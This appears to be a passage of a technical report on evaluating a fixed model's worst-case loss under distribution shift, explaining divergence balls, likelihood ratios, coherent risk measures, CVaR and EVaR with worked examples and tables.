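# Worst-case evaluation of a fixed model over divergence balls, and why CVaR and EVaR become overly conservative

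## Evaluating a fixed model against its worst plausible data distribution

Developers usually score a predictive model by its average loss on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. This average estimates how the model will do on more data of the same kind, but the data in deployment often differ. For example, a diagnostic model may make more errors at a new hospital where the patients are older or the policy for ordering laboratory tests is different, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Statisticians call this change in the data "dataset shift" or "distribution shift".

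Worst-case evaluation puts a number on this exposure before deployment. The evaluator leaves the model as it is, states which data distributions deployment might bring, and works out the highest average loss that any of them would produce. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, write this as a supremum, which in slightly different letters reads

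$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(m(X), Y)\big].$$

X is the input, such as a patient's record, and Y is the correct answer. The fixed model m turns X into a prediction m(X), and the loss ℓ measures how bad that prediction is given Y. E_Q denotes the average when X and Y follow the distribution Q. The uncertainty set 𝒰, sometimes called an ambiguity set or a robustness set, contains all the distributions that the evaluator regards as possible in deployment. The worst-case loss is the supremum of the average losses over 𝒰, meaning the smallest number that none of these averages exceeds. It equals the maximum whenever some distribution in 𝒰 attains it. 𝒰 normally includes the training distribution P, in which case the worst-case loss cannot be lower than the ordinary expected loss.

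All the data come from P. Nobody has yet observed Q, so the evaluator cannot estimate 𝒰 and has to specify it from knowledge of the domain. Thams and colleagues note that their methods treat the loss as a random variable with samples from P and do not require access to the model, which suits an outside auditor. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) frames the task as that of a third-party reviewer with a fixed model and a fixed test dataset. The losses should come from data not used in training, as Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) explicitly assume in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*. Otherwise, a model that has memorised its training examples would look safer than it is.

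### Robust training and accuracy estimation

The supremum also appears inside a larger problem. Distributionally robust optimization, which Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey at length, looks for the model or decision whose worst-case loss is lowest:

$$\inf_{m} \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(m(X), Y)\big].$$

Kuhn and colleagues call the inner part "nature's subproblem". An evaluator solves only that part, for one model, and does not change the model afterwards.

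Evaluating a fixed model takes much less computation than robust training. Li and colleagues describe a training method by Duchi and colleagues for a closely related worst case, which requires solving a convex program with n² variables at every gradient step when there are n data points. That is often infeasible, whereas an evaluation procedure can be applied to a model of any size, however it was trained. Over-conservatism also means different things in the two settings. Robust training can be overly conservative by reducing a model's everyday accuracy to protect against distributions that never occur. Evaluation leaves the model unchanged, so only the worst-case estimate can be too pessimistic. Much of the theory of divergence balls was developed for training, so criticisms from that literature do not automatically apply to evaluation.

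Another related problem is estimating accuracy on a known target distribution. Suppose the new hospital has already collected scans but has no diagnoses for them. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) reviews methods for this case, including ATC and DoC, which use the model's confidence on unlabelled target data to predict its accuracy there. These methods estimate performance on one distribution from which the evaluator has inputs, whereas worst-case evaluation covers a set of distributions and uses no data from any of them. *STAMP* also proposes a score that needs only source data, but the score is meant to rank candidate models by their likely performance elsewhere, not to find how high one model's loss could go.

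### Two running examples

Two small examples illustrate the arithmetic. The first, which Thams and colleagues also use, is a classifier with 80% accuracy, evaluated under the 0-1 loss. This loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate, 0.2, and the maximum loss is 1.

The other is a model with ten validation losses on a graded scale:

0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 1.5, 3.0.

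Their mean is 0.65 and their maximum is 3.0. The numbers are made up, but the pattern of many small losses and a few large ones is fairly common. In the calculations, we treat these ten points as the whole of P, each with probability 1/10.

### Likelihood ratios

To compute an average under Q from data that follow P, the evaluator reweights the data. The likelihood ratio w is the factor by which Q raises or lowers the probability of each data point relative to P. Where Q makes a kind of patient twice as common, w is 2, and where Q makes it half as common, w is 0.5. The weights are never negative and average to 1 under P, and the shifted loss is a weighted average of the observed losses:

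$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{P}[w \cdot \ell], \qquad w = \frac{dQ}{dP}.$$

If Q doubles the classifier's error rate from 20% to 40%, wrong answers get weight w = 0.4/0.2 = 2 and right answers get w = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The weights average to 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, as they must, and the reweighted loss is 0.2 × 2 × 1 = 0.4. Applying the same weights to the ten losses, with w = 2 on the two largest and w = 0.75 on the other eight, raises the mean from 0.65 to 1.05.

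Reweighting can make existing data rarer or more common, but it cannot create data that P never produces. It therefore requires Q to be absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Suppose that every scan in the training distribution comes from scanner A, and that a tenth of the scans in deployment will come from scanner B. The ratio on scanner B would be 0.1 divided by 0, and no weighting of the existing scans can represent the change. Reweighting does work if P contains both scanners and Q only one, because w is then 0 on the scanner that disappears.

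### f-divergences, balls and the radius

The set 𝒰 has to stop somewhere, and a common way to bound it is to limit how far the weights may stray from 1. An f-divergence measures this with a convex function f for which f(1) = 0:

$$D_f(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_{P}[f(w)].$$

If Q equals P, then w is 1 everywhere and the divergence is 0. Because f is convex and the weights average to 1, the divergence cannot be negative, by Jensen's inequality. The choice of f determines how the divergence penalises weights that differ from 1.

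The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, comes from f(w) = w ln w. Kuhn and colleagues write the function as w ln w − w + 1, which gives the same value since the extra terms average to zero. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. For the classifier whose error rate doubles from 20% to 40%, the KL divergence is

0.4 × ln 2 + 0.6 × ln 0.75 ≈ 0.105 nats.

The reweighting of the ten losses has the same divergence because it puts the same weights on the same shares of the data. Other functions f give different values for this shift, so a radius is meaningful only when the divergence is specified. The chi-square divergence, with f(w) = (w − 1)², is 0.25. The total variation distance, with f(w) = ½|w − 1|, is 0.2, which is the probability moved from right answers to wrong ones.

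The KL divergence is also not symmetric. Here we use KL(Q‖P), where Q is the shifted distribution and P is the training distribution. For the same change, KL(P‖Q) is about 0.092 nats.

A divergence ball is the set of all distributions whose divergence from P is at most a chosen radius r. At r = 0 the ball contains only P, so the worst-case loss is the ordinary mean. At r = 0.05 nats, the classifier's error rate ranges from about 8.5% to about 33.5% across the KL ball. The ball therefore includes shifts that help the model as well as shifts that hurt it, and the supremum is the upper end of this range. The shift to a 40% error rate enters the ball only once the radius reaches 0.105 nats.

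The scanner example shows that divergences differ in more than scale. A new scanner makes the KL divergence infinite even if few scans come from it, so no KL ball of finite radius contains that shift. The total variation distance is only 0.1 when a tenth of the scans come from scanner B. Kuhn and colleagues therefore distinguish the full ball from a "restricted" one, which keeps only the distributions that are absolutely continuous with respect to P. The restricted ball is the natural choice for an evaluator who has only losses from P, and so has no losses from scanner B to reweight.

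### Coherent risk measures

Finance arrived at the same mathematics from the other side. A risk measure turns an uncertain loss into a single number, and a coherent one obeys a short list of rules. Ang, Sun and Yao (2015), in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures*, list five:

- a loss that is certain has a risk equal to itself;
- a blend of two losses is no riskier than the same blend of their separate risks;
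- a loss that is never larger than another has no larger a risk;
- multiplying a loss by a positive number multiplies its risk by that number;
- a technical closedness condition holds for limits of losses.

The dual representation theorem, which Ang and colleagues take from Rockafellar, connects these rules to distribution shift, which is not part of any of them. A risk measure is coherent if and only if it is the supremum of E_P[w·ℓ] over some closed convex set of likelihood ratios w, and the measure determines that set uniquely. Every coherent risk measure is therefore a worst-case expected loss over some uncertainty set, so choosing the measure also means choosing the set.

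If the set contains only w = 1, the risk measure is the mean loss, which is 0.2 for the classifier and 0.65 for the ten losses. If it contains every possible likelihood ratio, the risk measure is the maximum loss, which is 1 for the classifier and 3.0 for the ten losses. Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction of the data, and Entropic Value-at-Risk (EVaR), the worst-case mean loss over a KL ball, lie between these extremes.

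CVaR and EVaR both have a level α between 0 and 1, but papers differ on whether a smaller α is stricter or milder. In this report, smaller is stricter. CVaR at α = 0.2 is the mean loss over the worst 20% of the data, and EVaR at α = 0.2 is the worst-case loss over the KL ball of radius −ln 0.2, about 1.61 nats. At α = 1 both reduce to the mean. Li and colleagues also use α this way, as the smallest share of the data that a subpopulation may have. Ang and colleagues write CVaR with the factor 1/(1 − α), so their α = 0.8 corresponds to 0.2 here. Thams and colleagues use both conventions in one paper. In their account of CVaR, α is the fraction itself, but in their appendix on conditional subpopulations, α = 0.8 denotes a 20% subpopulation. A reader who takes a level from one source and a formula from another can easily end up with a mild case instead of a severe one.

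### What the uncertainty set should contain

The evaluation now depends on the choice of 𝒰, which has to meet two competing requirements. For robust optimization, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, say the set should be rich enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence, but small enough to exclude "pathological distributions" that would lead to overly conservative decisions. Thams and colleagues similarly want a set used for evaluation to capture the expected shifts without being overly conservative.

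The distribution that the ball must contain depends on whether the concern is sampling error or distribution shift. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn address sampling error, which arises because the data are a finite sample from the true distribution. They find KL balls unsuitable for this purpose because a KL ball around a finite sample contains only reweightings of the sampled points, so it never contains a continuous true distribution. When evaluating a model under distribution shift, we instead centre the ball on P itself and use the validation sample only to estimate the worst-case performance. The ball must then contain the deployment distribution, and no amount of data from P can confirm that it does.

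If the set leaves out a shift that later occurs, the model's loss in deployment may exceed the worst-case loss, and the model may have been approved on a false assurance. Including shifts that will not occur may make the worst-case loss far too high, so that a sound model fails its review. Thams and colleagues give the example of a hospital that orders laboratory tests for all of its healthy patients and none of its sick ones. No hospital works that way, but a model that treats a test order as a sign of disease would perform very badly under this shift.

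Researchers adopted divergence balls partly because earlier sets of distributions were too wide. Work in robust optimization had often fixed only a few moments of the distribution, such as its mean and variance, and Kuhn and colleagues recount that such sets always include implausible distributions that ample historical data would rule out. An evaluator can shrink a ball by reducing its radius. But the radius limits only how far the distribution may move, not in which direction, so even a small ball includes every shift, however odd, whose divergence is small enough. Narrower sets also restrict the direction, for instance by letting only chosen attributes shift, or by letting only named mechanisms change by a bounded amount.

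## Conditional Value-at-Risk: the worst subpopulation of a given size

CVaR corresponds to a simple limit on distribution shift, under which no data point may become more than 1/α times as common as in the training distribution. The usual definition, from finance, starts instead from a quantile of the losses.

### Value-at-Risk, CVaR and ties

Let L be the loss of the fixed model on a random data point from P. The Value-at-Risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest number that L exceeds with probability at most α:

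$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L) = \min\{t : P(L > t) \le \alpha\}.$$

For the ten losses, the VaR at α = 0.2 is 0.7, because only two losses are larger. VaR appears in financial regulations, but Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) object in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* that it doesn't measure how large the losses beyond the threshold are. If the largest loss were 30 instead of 3.0, the VaR would still be 0.7. VaR is also not coherent, so by the dual representation theorem it isn't the worst-case expected loss over any uncertainty set.

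CVaR averages the losses in the tail beyond the VaR. At α = 0.2 the tail of the ten losses contains 1.5 and 3.0, so CVaR is 2.25. At α = 0.1 only the largest loss remains, and CVaR is 3.0.

The phrase "beyond the VaR" becomes ambiguous when some of the probability sits exactly on the threshold. At α = 0.25 the worst quarter of the data is two and a half points, and the VaR is again 0.7. The losses strictly above 0.7 have a mean of 2.25, but they make up only 20% of the data. The losses of 0.7 or more have a mean of 1.73 and make up 30%. Rockafellar and Uryasev's solution is to split the point on the threshold, so that the tail has a probability of exactly α:

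(3.0 + 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) / 2.5 = 1.94.

They show that this version is coherent and that the two unsplit averages are not. Splitting matters for any finite dataset, especially under the 0-1 loss, which takes only two values, so for almost every α the cutoff falls among examples with equal loss.

Papers are not always careful about this. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, first describe CVaR as the mean of the losses at or above the VaR, which would give 1.73 here. Their proofs use a formula that gives 1.94. Names vary as well: "mean shortfall", "expected shortfall" and "tail VaR" sometimes mean CVaR and sometimes one of the unsplit averages. An equivalent definition, which Li and colleagues include in their account, avoids the problem by averaging the VaR over all levels from 0 to α:

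$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_t(L)\,dt.$$

### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, gave a formula for CVaR that doesn't require finding the quantile first. They assumed a loss distribution without ties, and their 2002 paper extended the result to every distribution with a finite mean:

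$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(L-\eta)_+\big]\right\}.$$

Here (L − η)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds η, or zero if it doesn't.

To see why the best η is the VaR, raise η by a small amount d. The first term grows by d. Every loss above η now has an excess that is smaller by d, so the second term falls by d × P(L > η)/α. The expression therefore changes at the rate

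$$1 - \frac{P(L > \eta)}{\alpha}.$$

This rate is negative while more than an α-fraction of the losses lie above η, so raising η lowers the expression. Once less than an α-fraction lie above η, raising it further increases the expression. The minimum is therefore at the VaR, where P(L > η) falls to α or jumps below it. There the expression equals the threshold plus the tail's average excess over it, which is the tail mean. This holds even with ties, because a point at the threshold that is only partly in the tail has zero excess.

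On the ten losses with α = 0.2, η = 0.7 gives 0.7 + 0.31/0.2 = 2.25. Every η from 0.7 to 1.5 gives the same value, since no loss lies between those two numbers. An η outside that range gives a value that is too high. For example, η = 0.4 gives 2.4 and η = 2 gives 2.5. Every η therefore yields an upper bound on CVaR, and an evaluator who knows P but chooses η carelessly will overstate the risk.

### From a tail average to a worst-case shift

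Now consider an adversary who picks the likelihood ratio w in order to make the expected loss as high as possible. The weights must average to 1, as always, and none may exceed 1/α:

$$\sup_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_P[w L] \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le w \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\quad \mathbb{E}_P[w]=1.$$

Suppose the adversary has given some high losses weights below the cap of 1/α and some lower losses positive weights. It can then move a small probability ε from the lower losses to the higher ones. The weights still average to 1, and if ε is small enough they stay between 0 and 1/α. If the losses differ by d, the expected loss rises by εd, so the original weights were not the worst possible. The worst-case weights must therefore be 1/α for every loss above some threshold and 0 for every loss below it. Any points on the threshold receive whatever weight brings the average to 1.

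A short calculation confirms that no other choice does better. Call these weights w\*, call the threshold η, and let w be any other permitted weights. Because w and w\* both average to 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[w^* L] - \mathbb{E}_P[w L] = \mathbb{E}_P\big[(w^* - w)(L - \eta)\big].$$

Where L is above η, w\* is at the cap, so neither factor is negative. Where L is below η, w\* is zero, so neither factor is positive. The product is therefore never negative, so w\* gives the highest expected loss.

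With α = 0.2 the cap is 5, so the adversary gives the losses 1.5 and 3.0 weight 5 each. Each then has probability one half, and the expected loss is 2.25. With α = 0.25 the cap is 4, so the two largest losses have probability 0.4 each. The remaining 0.2 goes to the loss of 0.7, which gets weight 2. The expected loss is 1.94, the same as the split tail average.

The agreement with the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula holds in general. For any permitted w and any η,

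$$\mathbb{E}_P[wL] = \eta + \mathbb{E}_P[w(L-\eta)] \le \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}_P\big[(L-\eta)_+\big].$$

The inequality holds because dropping the negative terms and raising the other weights to the cap cannot lower the average. It becomes an equality when w = w\* and η = VaR, so the highest expected loss over w equals the lowest value over η.

### Why the cap describes subpopulations

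The distributions with w ≤ 1/α are the subpopulations that make up at least an α-fraction of P. A distribution Q is such a subpopulation if P is a mixture

$$P = aQ + (1-a)Q', \qquad a \ge \alpha,$$

where Q′ describes the rest of the data. In a mixture like this, aQ can't exceed P anywhere, so the likelihood ratio of Q is at most 1/a, which is at most 1/α. Conversely, suppose that w never exceeds 1/α, with α below 1. Then αQ never exceeds P, and the remainder P − αQ, divided by 1 − α, is a proper distribution that can serve as Q′. The quantity αw is the share of each kind of data point that belongs to the subpopulation. At α = 0.25, the worst subpopulation of the ten losses takes in all the data with losses of 3.0 and 1.5 and half the data with a loss of 0.7.

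CVaR therefore bounds the model's mean loss on groups that nobody has identified. If a group makes up at least 20% of the training distribution, the mean loss on it is at most the CVaR at α = 0.2. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study worst-case training partly because of such groups, citing speech recognisers that are inaccurate for people with minority accents. The bound covers changes in how common the group is, but assumes that the data within the group stay the same.

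The adversary selects directly on the loss, so the cases that the model gets most wrong count as a subpopulation if there are enough of them, even if they share no recognisable trait. An evaluator who wants to consider only groups defined by age or race can instead take the CVaR of the conditional risk, which is the expected loss given those attributes.

### CVaR as a limiting divergence ball

A cap on the weights doesn't look like a divergence ball, but Duchi and Namkoong show that it is a limiting case. They take the function

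$$f(w) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } 0 \le w \le 1/\alpha,\\ +\infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This function is convex and has f(1) = 0, so it defines an f-divergence. The divergence is 0 if the weights stay within the cap and infinite if they exceed it with positive probability. Every finite radius therefore gives the same ball, and α enters through f instead of the radius. Unlike the KL divergence, this one is 0 for many distributions that differ from P.

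The Rényi divergences reach the same set in a way that keeps α in the radius. The Rényi divergence of order k is

$$D_k(Q\,\|\,P) = \frac{1}{k-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_P[w^k].$$

The Rényi divergence of order k becomes the KL divergence as k approaches 1. Higher orders give more influence to the largest weights, and as k goes to infinity the divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest weight. For the classifier whose error rate doubles from 20% to 40%, the divergence is 0.105 nats at order 1, 0.223 at order 2 and ln 2 ≈ 0.693 in the limit. The CVaR set is the ball of radius −ln α in this limiting divergence, and EVaR uses the KL ball of the same radius.

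There is also a route through ordinary f-divergences based on the powers wᵏ. Duchi and Namkoong scale these so that a ball of radius r contains the weights with

$$\mathbb{E}_P[w^k]^{1/k} \le \big(1 + k(k-1)r\big)^{1/k}.$$

As k grows, the left side approaches the largest weight. For the ball to approach the CVaR set, the right side must stay at 1/α, so r must grow with k. If r is fixed, the right side falls to 1 and the ball shrinks towards P.

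### How the value moves with α

At α = 1 the cap forces every weight to be 1, which leaves the mean loss of 0.65. Lowering α raises the cap and gives the adversary more freedom:

| Level α | Largest permitted weight | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.18 |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 0.4 | 1.73 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.7 | 1.94 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.7 | 2.25 |
| 0.15 | 6.67 | 1.5 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.5 | 3.00 |
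| 0.05 | 20 | 3.0 | 3.00 |

CVaR changes continuously with α, even where VaR jumps. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove this for general distributions and show that a small reduction d in α raises CVaR by about d × (CVaR − VaR)/α. At α = 0.25, where the gap between CVaR and VaR is 1.24, reducing α by 0.01 adds about 0.05. CVaR stops rising once α falls to the probability of the largest loss, here 0.1, because the adversary can then put all the probability on that loss.

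Li and colleagues suggest using a known group as a guide to choosing α. In a dataset on dosing the blood thinner warfarin, they wanted good performance for patients aged 50 or over of every race. The least represented of these groups made up 5% of the data, so they chose α = 0.05. They also propose fixing the highest acceptable mean loss and finding the smallest α at which the worst case still meets it. A smaller value indicates a more robust model. If the highest acceptable mean loss for our ten-loss model is 2.0, this α is about 0.24. Every subpopulation that makes up at least 24% of the data then has an acceptable mean loss, but some smaller ones do not.

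### Estimating CVaR from a finite sample

In practice the evaluator has n validation losses and not P itself. The standard estimate replaces the expectation in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with the sample average:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i-\eta)_+\right\}.$$

This is the same as sorting the losses and averaging the largest αn of them. If αn isn't a whole number, the next loss counts in part. With 250 examples and α = 0.01, the estimate uses the two largest losses and half of the third.

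A large validation set can therefore be a small sample for estimating CVaR. With 2,000 examples and α = 0.01, the estimate averages only the 20 largest losses, and if the tail is well behaved, its uncertainty is of the same order as that of a mean of 20 observations. The other 1,980 examples only help to locate the threshold. When α is 1/n or less, the estimate is the largest observed loss, and lowering α further does not change it, even if unseen losses are much worse.

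The estimate is also too low on average. For any fixed η the sample formula is correct on average, but we then choose the η that minimises it on this particular sample. The average of these minima can't exceed the minimum of the averages, which is the true CVaR. Suppose we draw ten new examples from the ten-loss distribution and estimate CVaR at α = 0.1, where the true value is 3.0. About 35% of such samples (0.9¹⁰) don't contain the loss of 3.0, and the estimate is then 1.5 or less. At α = 0.2 the estimate can also be too high. About 26% of samples contain the loss of 3.0 at least twice, which gives an estimate of 3.0 when the true value is 2.25.

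### Heavy tails

Estimation becomes much harder if very large losses are rare but not rare enough. This can't happen with the 0-1 loss, which is bounded, but it can with squared error or the logarithmic loss. Mulumudi and colleagues study non-negative losses for which the mean of L^(1+λ) is at most some constant M, with λ between 0 and 1. This allows the variance to be infinite. For a fixed model, they bound the estimation error by a multiple of

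$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,M^{1/(1+\lambda)}\,n^{-\lambda/(1+\lambda)}.$$

With λ close to 1, halving the bound takes about four times as much data, as for an ordinary mean. With λ = 0.5 it takes eight times as much, and with λ = 0.25 it takes 32 times as much. The bound also has a factor of 1/α, so moving to a stricter level, from α = 0.1 to α = 0.01, multiplies it by ten. At λ = 0.5, offsetting that increase takes a thousand times as much data.

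According to their theorem, the bound also grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the permitted probability of failure, so requiring greater confidence loosens it only slightly. This is doubtful for the plain estimate, because one enormous loss in the sample can raise the estimate without limit, and the moment condition makes such losses uncommon but not exponentially rare. Logarithmic dependence is typical of estimators that cap extreme observations. The rate in n still holds for the plain estimate at a fixed level of confidence.

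Mulumudi and colleagues trace some of the instability to the threshold, which must be estimated from the same data as the tail average. If hardly any losses lie near the VaR, a tiny change in the distribution can move the VaR a lot. This matters less for an evaluator, because CVaR may barely change. If one percentage point of probability moves from the loss of 0 to the loss of 1.5 in our example, the VaR at α = 0.2 jumps from 0.7 to 1.5, but CVaR stays at 2.25. In their expansion of the estimation error, when the loss distribution has a positive density around the VaR, the error from estimating the threshold shrinks roughly like (ln n)/n, faster than the error in the tail average.

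Changes in the tail itself matter more. For bounded losses, moving a small amount of probability changes CVaR at most in proportion to that amount, divided by α. Under the heavy-tail condition, Mulumudi and colleagues prove that the change can be of the order of the moved probability raised to the power λ/(1+λ), again divided by α. At λ = 0.5, moving a thousandth of the probability contributes a factor of 0.1 instead of 0.001, so a handful of corrupted records could have a large effect. To limit this effect, they propose splitting the sample into blocks, capping the extreme losses in each, and taking the median across blocks before minimising over η. They regard the method as impractical for training high-dimensional models, but with a fixed model the search is only over η, so the difficulty largely disappears. In an evaluation, however, capping can hide real extreme losses along with the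 corrupted ones.

They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which one model has a strictly lower true CVaR than another, yet adding or removing a single observation can reverse their ranking on the sample. The probability of drawing such a fragile sample is at least a constant times n^(−λ)/(ln n)². This bound is small for large samples (about 0.0001 times the unspecified constant when n = 10,000 and λ = 0.5), and the losses were designed to produce the effect. Someone comparing two models on heavy-tailed losses should still check whether the ranking changes when the largest loss is removed. The result doesn't show that the CVaR estimate for one fixed model is usually unstable.

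## Entropic Value-at-Risk: the worst distribution in a Kullback–Leibler ball

EVaR is the mean loss under the worst distribution in a KL ball. CVaR caps every likelihood ratio at 1/α, but this distribution can make a few data points much more than 1/α times as common, as long as the divergence stays within the ball's radius. Like CVaR, EVaR comes from finance, and its original definition concerns tail probabilities rather than distribution shift.

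### The definition from Chernoff's inequality

Ahmadi-Javid (2012), in *Entropic Value-at-Risk*, introduced EVaR as the tightest upper bound on VaR that follows from Chernoff's inequality. This inequality bounds the probability of a large loss by means of an exponential average. For any t > 0, the loss L is at least a exactly when e^(tL) is at least e^(ta). A non-negative quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c, so

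$$P(L \ge a) \le \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{tL}\big]\,e^{-ta}.$$

Setting the right side equal to α and solving for a gives

$$a_t = \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[e^{tL}]}{\alpha}.$$

The loss reaches a_t with probability at most α, so the VaR at level α is at most a_t. Every t gives a valid bound, and EVaR is the lowest of them:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(L) = \inf_{t>0}\;\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[e^{tL}]}{\alpha}.$$

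*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) follows the same steps for rewards, where low values are bad, so the signs flip.

For the ten losses at α = 0.2, the bound is 4.12 at t = 0.5, 2.86 at t = 1 and 2.77 at t = 3. The lowest bound is 2.68, at t ≈ 1.64. This is a loose bound on the VaR, which is 0.7, but an evaluator would want it because it is also exactly the worst-case loss over a KL ball.

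### Exponential tilting and the KL ball

The claim is that

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(L) = \sup\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[L] : \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) \le -\ln\alpha\big\}.$$

The proof uses distributions that reweight each data point in proportion to the exponential of its loss. For a given t, let Q_t be the distribution with likelihood ratio

$$w_t = \frac{e^{tL}}{\mathbb{E}_P[e^{tL}]}.$$

This reweighting is called exponential tilting. At t = 0 it leaves P unchanged, and a larger t moves more probability to the high losses.

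Take any Q with likelihood ratio w and finite KL divergence from P. Writing ln w as ln(w/w_t) + ln w_t and averaging under Q gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_t) + t\,\mathbb{E}_Q[L] - \ln\mathbb{E}_P[e^{tL}].$$

KL(Q‖Q_t) cannot be negative, so dropping it and rearranging leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L] \le \frac{1}{t}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\mathbb{E}_P[e^{tL}]\Big).$$

This inequality is part of the Donsker–Varadhan variational formula. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler (2017) prove a version of the formula for some unbounded losses in *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces*. If Q lies in the ball, its divergence is at most −ln α, so the right side is at most a_t. That holds for every t, so no distribution in the ball has a mean loss above EVaR.

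A distribution Q reaches EVaR if the dropped term is zero and the divergence of Q from P equals the radius, −ln α. Choosing Q = Q_t makes the dropped term zero, so we need a t for which Q_t has the right divergence. The divergence of Q_t from P is 0 at t = 0 and grows at the rate t × Var(L), where the variance is taken under Q_t. For a bounded loss, it approaches −ln P(L = max) as t goes to infinity, because Q_t concentrates on the maximum loss. If the maximum loss has probability below α, exactly one t therefore gives a divergence of −ln α, and that Q_t is the worst distribution. If the maximum loss has probability α or more, as often happens with the 0-1 loss, the ball contains a distribution with all its probability on the maximum, and EVaR equals the maximum.

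Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, checked the equality numerically on five possible losses (0, 2, 4, 8 and 100). They separately solved the constrained problem over distributions and the one-dimensional problem over t, and the answers agreed to within 0.00012.

*Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) gives a graphical version of the same result, shown here with the signs changed to suit losses. On a plot of Λ(t) = ln E_P[e^(tL)], a line from the point −r on the vertical axis, where r is the radius, to the curve at t has slope (Λ(t) + r)/t, which is the expression that EVaR minimises. The line with the lowest slope is tangent to the curve, so its slope equals the curve's slope at that t, which is the mean loss under Q_t.

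They also point out that the problem can be reversed. Among all distributions with a given mean loss higher than the mean under P, the one closest to P in KL divergence is again a tilted version of P. An evaluator can therefore set the highest acceptable mean loss and calculate the smallest shift that would produce it. For the ten losses, a mean of 2.0 requires a divergence of at least 0.745 nats, which corresponds to α ≈ 0.47.

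### Mean, CVaR, EVaR and maximum

At the same α, the four measures always come in the same order:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[L] \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) \;\le\; \mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(L) \;\le\; \max L.$$

The CVaR set contains P itself, so CVaR is at least the mean. For the middle inequality, suppose that w never exceeds 1/α. Then ln w never exceeds −ln α, and neither does its average:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_Q[\ln w] \le -\ln\alpha.$$

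Every distribution that CVaR considers therefore lies in the KL ball, so EVaR, the supremum over this larger set, is at least as large as CVaR. The last inequality holds because an average cannot exceed the maximum. Papers on rewards, such as *Computing Monetary Risk Measures in Linear Time* (2026), reverse the order of VaR, CVaR and EVaR because the most cautious value of a reward is the lowest.

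CVaR limits every likelihood ratio w to at most 1/α. EVaR's KL ball limits only the average of ln w under Q, so the geometric mean of the ratios is at most 1/α, but individual ratios can be far larger. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the training distribution. At α = 0.2, the CVaR adversary can raise its share to at most 5%, while the EVaR adversary can raise it to about 50%. For a group that makes up 0.1%, the limits are 0.5% and about 32%.

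For the ten losses, the gap between the measures is widest at mild levels:

| Level α | KL radius (nats) | Tilt t | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.97 | 1.18 | 1.95 |
| 0.3 | 1.204 | 1.31 | 1.73 | 2.40 |
| 0.25 | 1.386 | 1.45 | 1.94 | 2.53 |
| 0.2 | 1.609 | 1.64 | 2.25 | 2.68 |
| 0.15 | 1.897 | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.84 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | none | 3.00 | 3.00 |

At α = 0.1, both measures equal the maximum loss, 3.0, because that loss has probability 0.1. No finite t minimizes the bound a_t, which approaches 3.0 as t grows.

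### The two worst distributions side by side

At α = 0.2 the two adversaries reweight the ten losses very differently:

| Loss | CVaR weight | EVaR weight | Probability under CVaR | Probability under EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 (each of two) | 0 | 0.07 | 0% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 (each of two) | 0 | 0.09 | 0% | 0.9% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.12 | 0% | 1.2% |
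| 0.7 | 0 | 0.20 | 0% | 2.0% |
| 1.5 | 5 | 0.73 | 50% | 7.3% |
| 3.0 | 5 | 8.47 | 50% | 84.7% |

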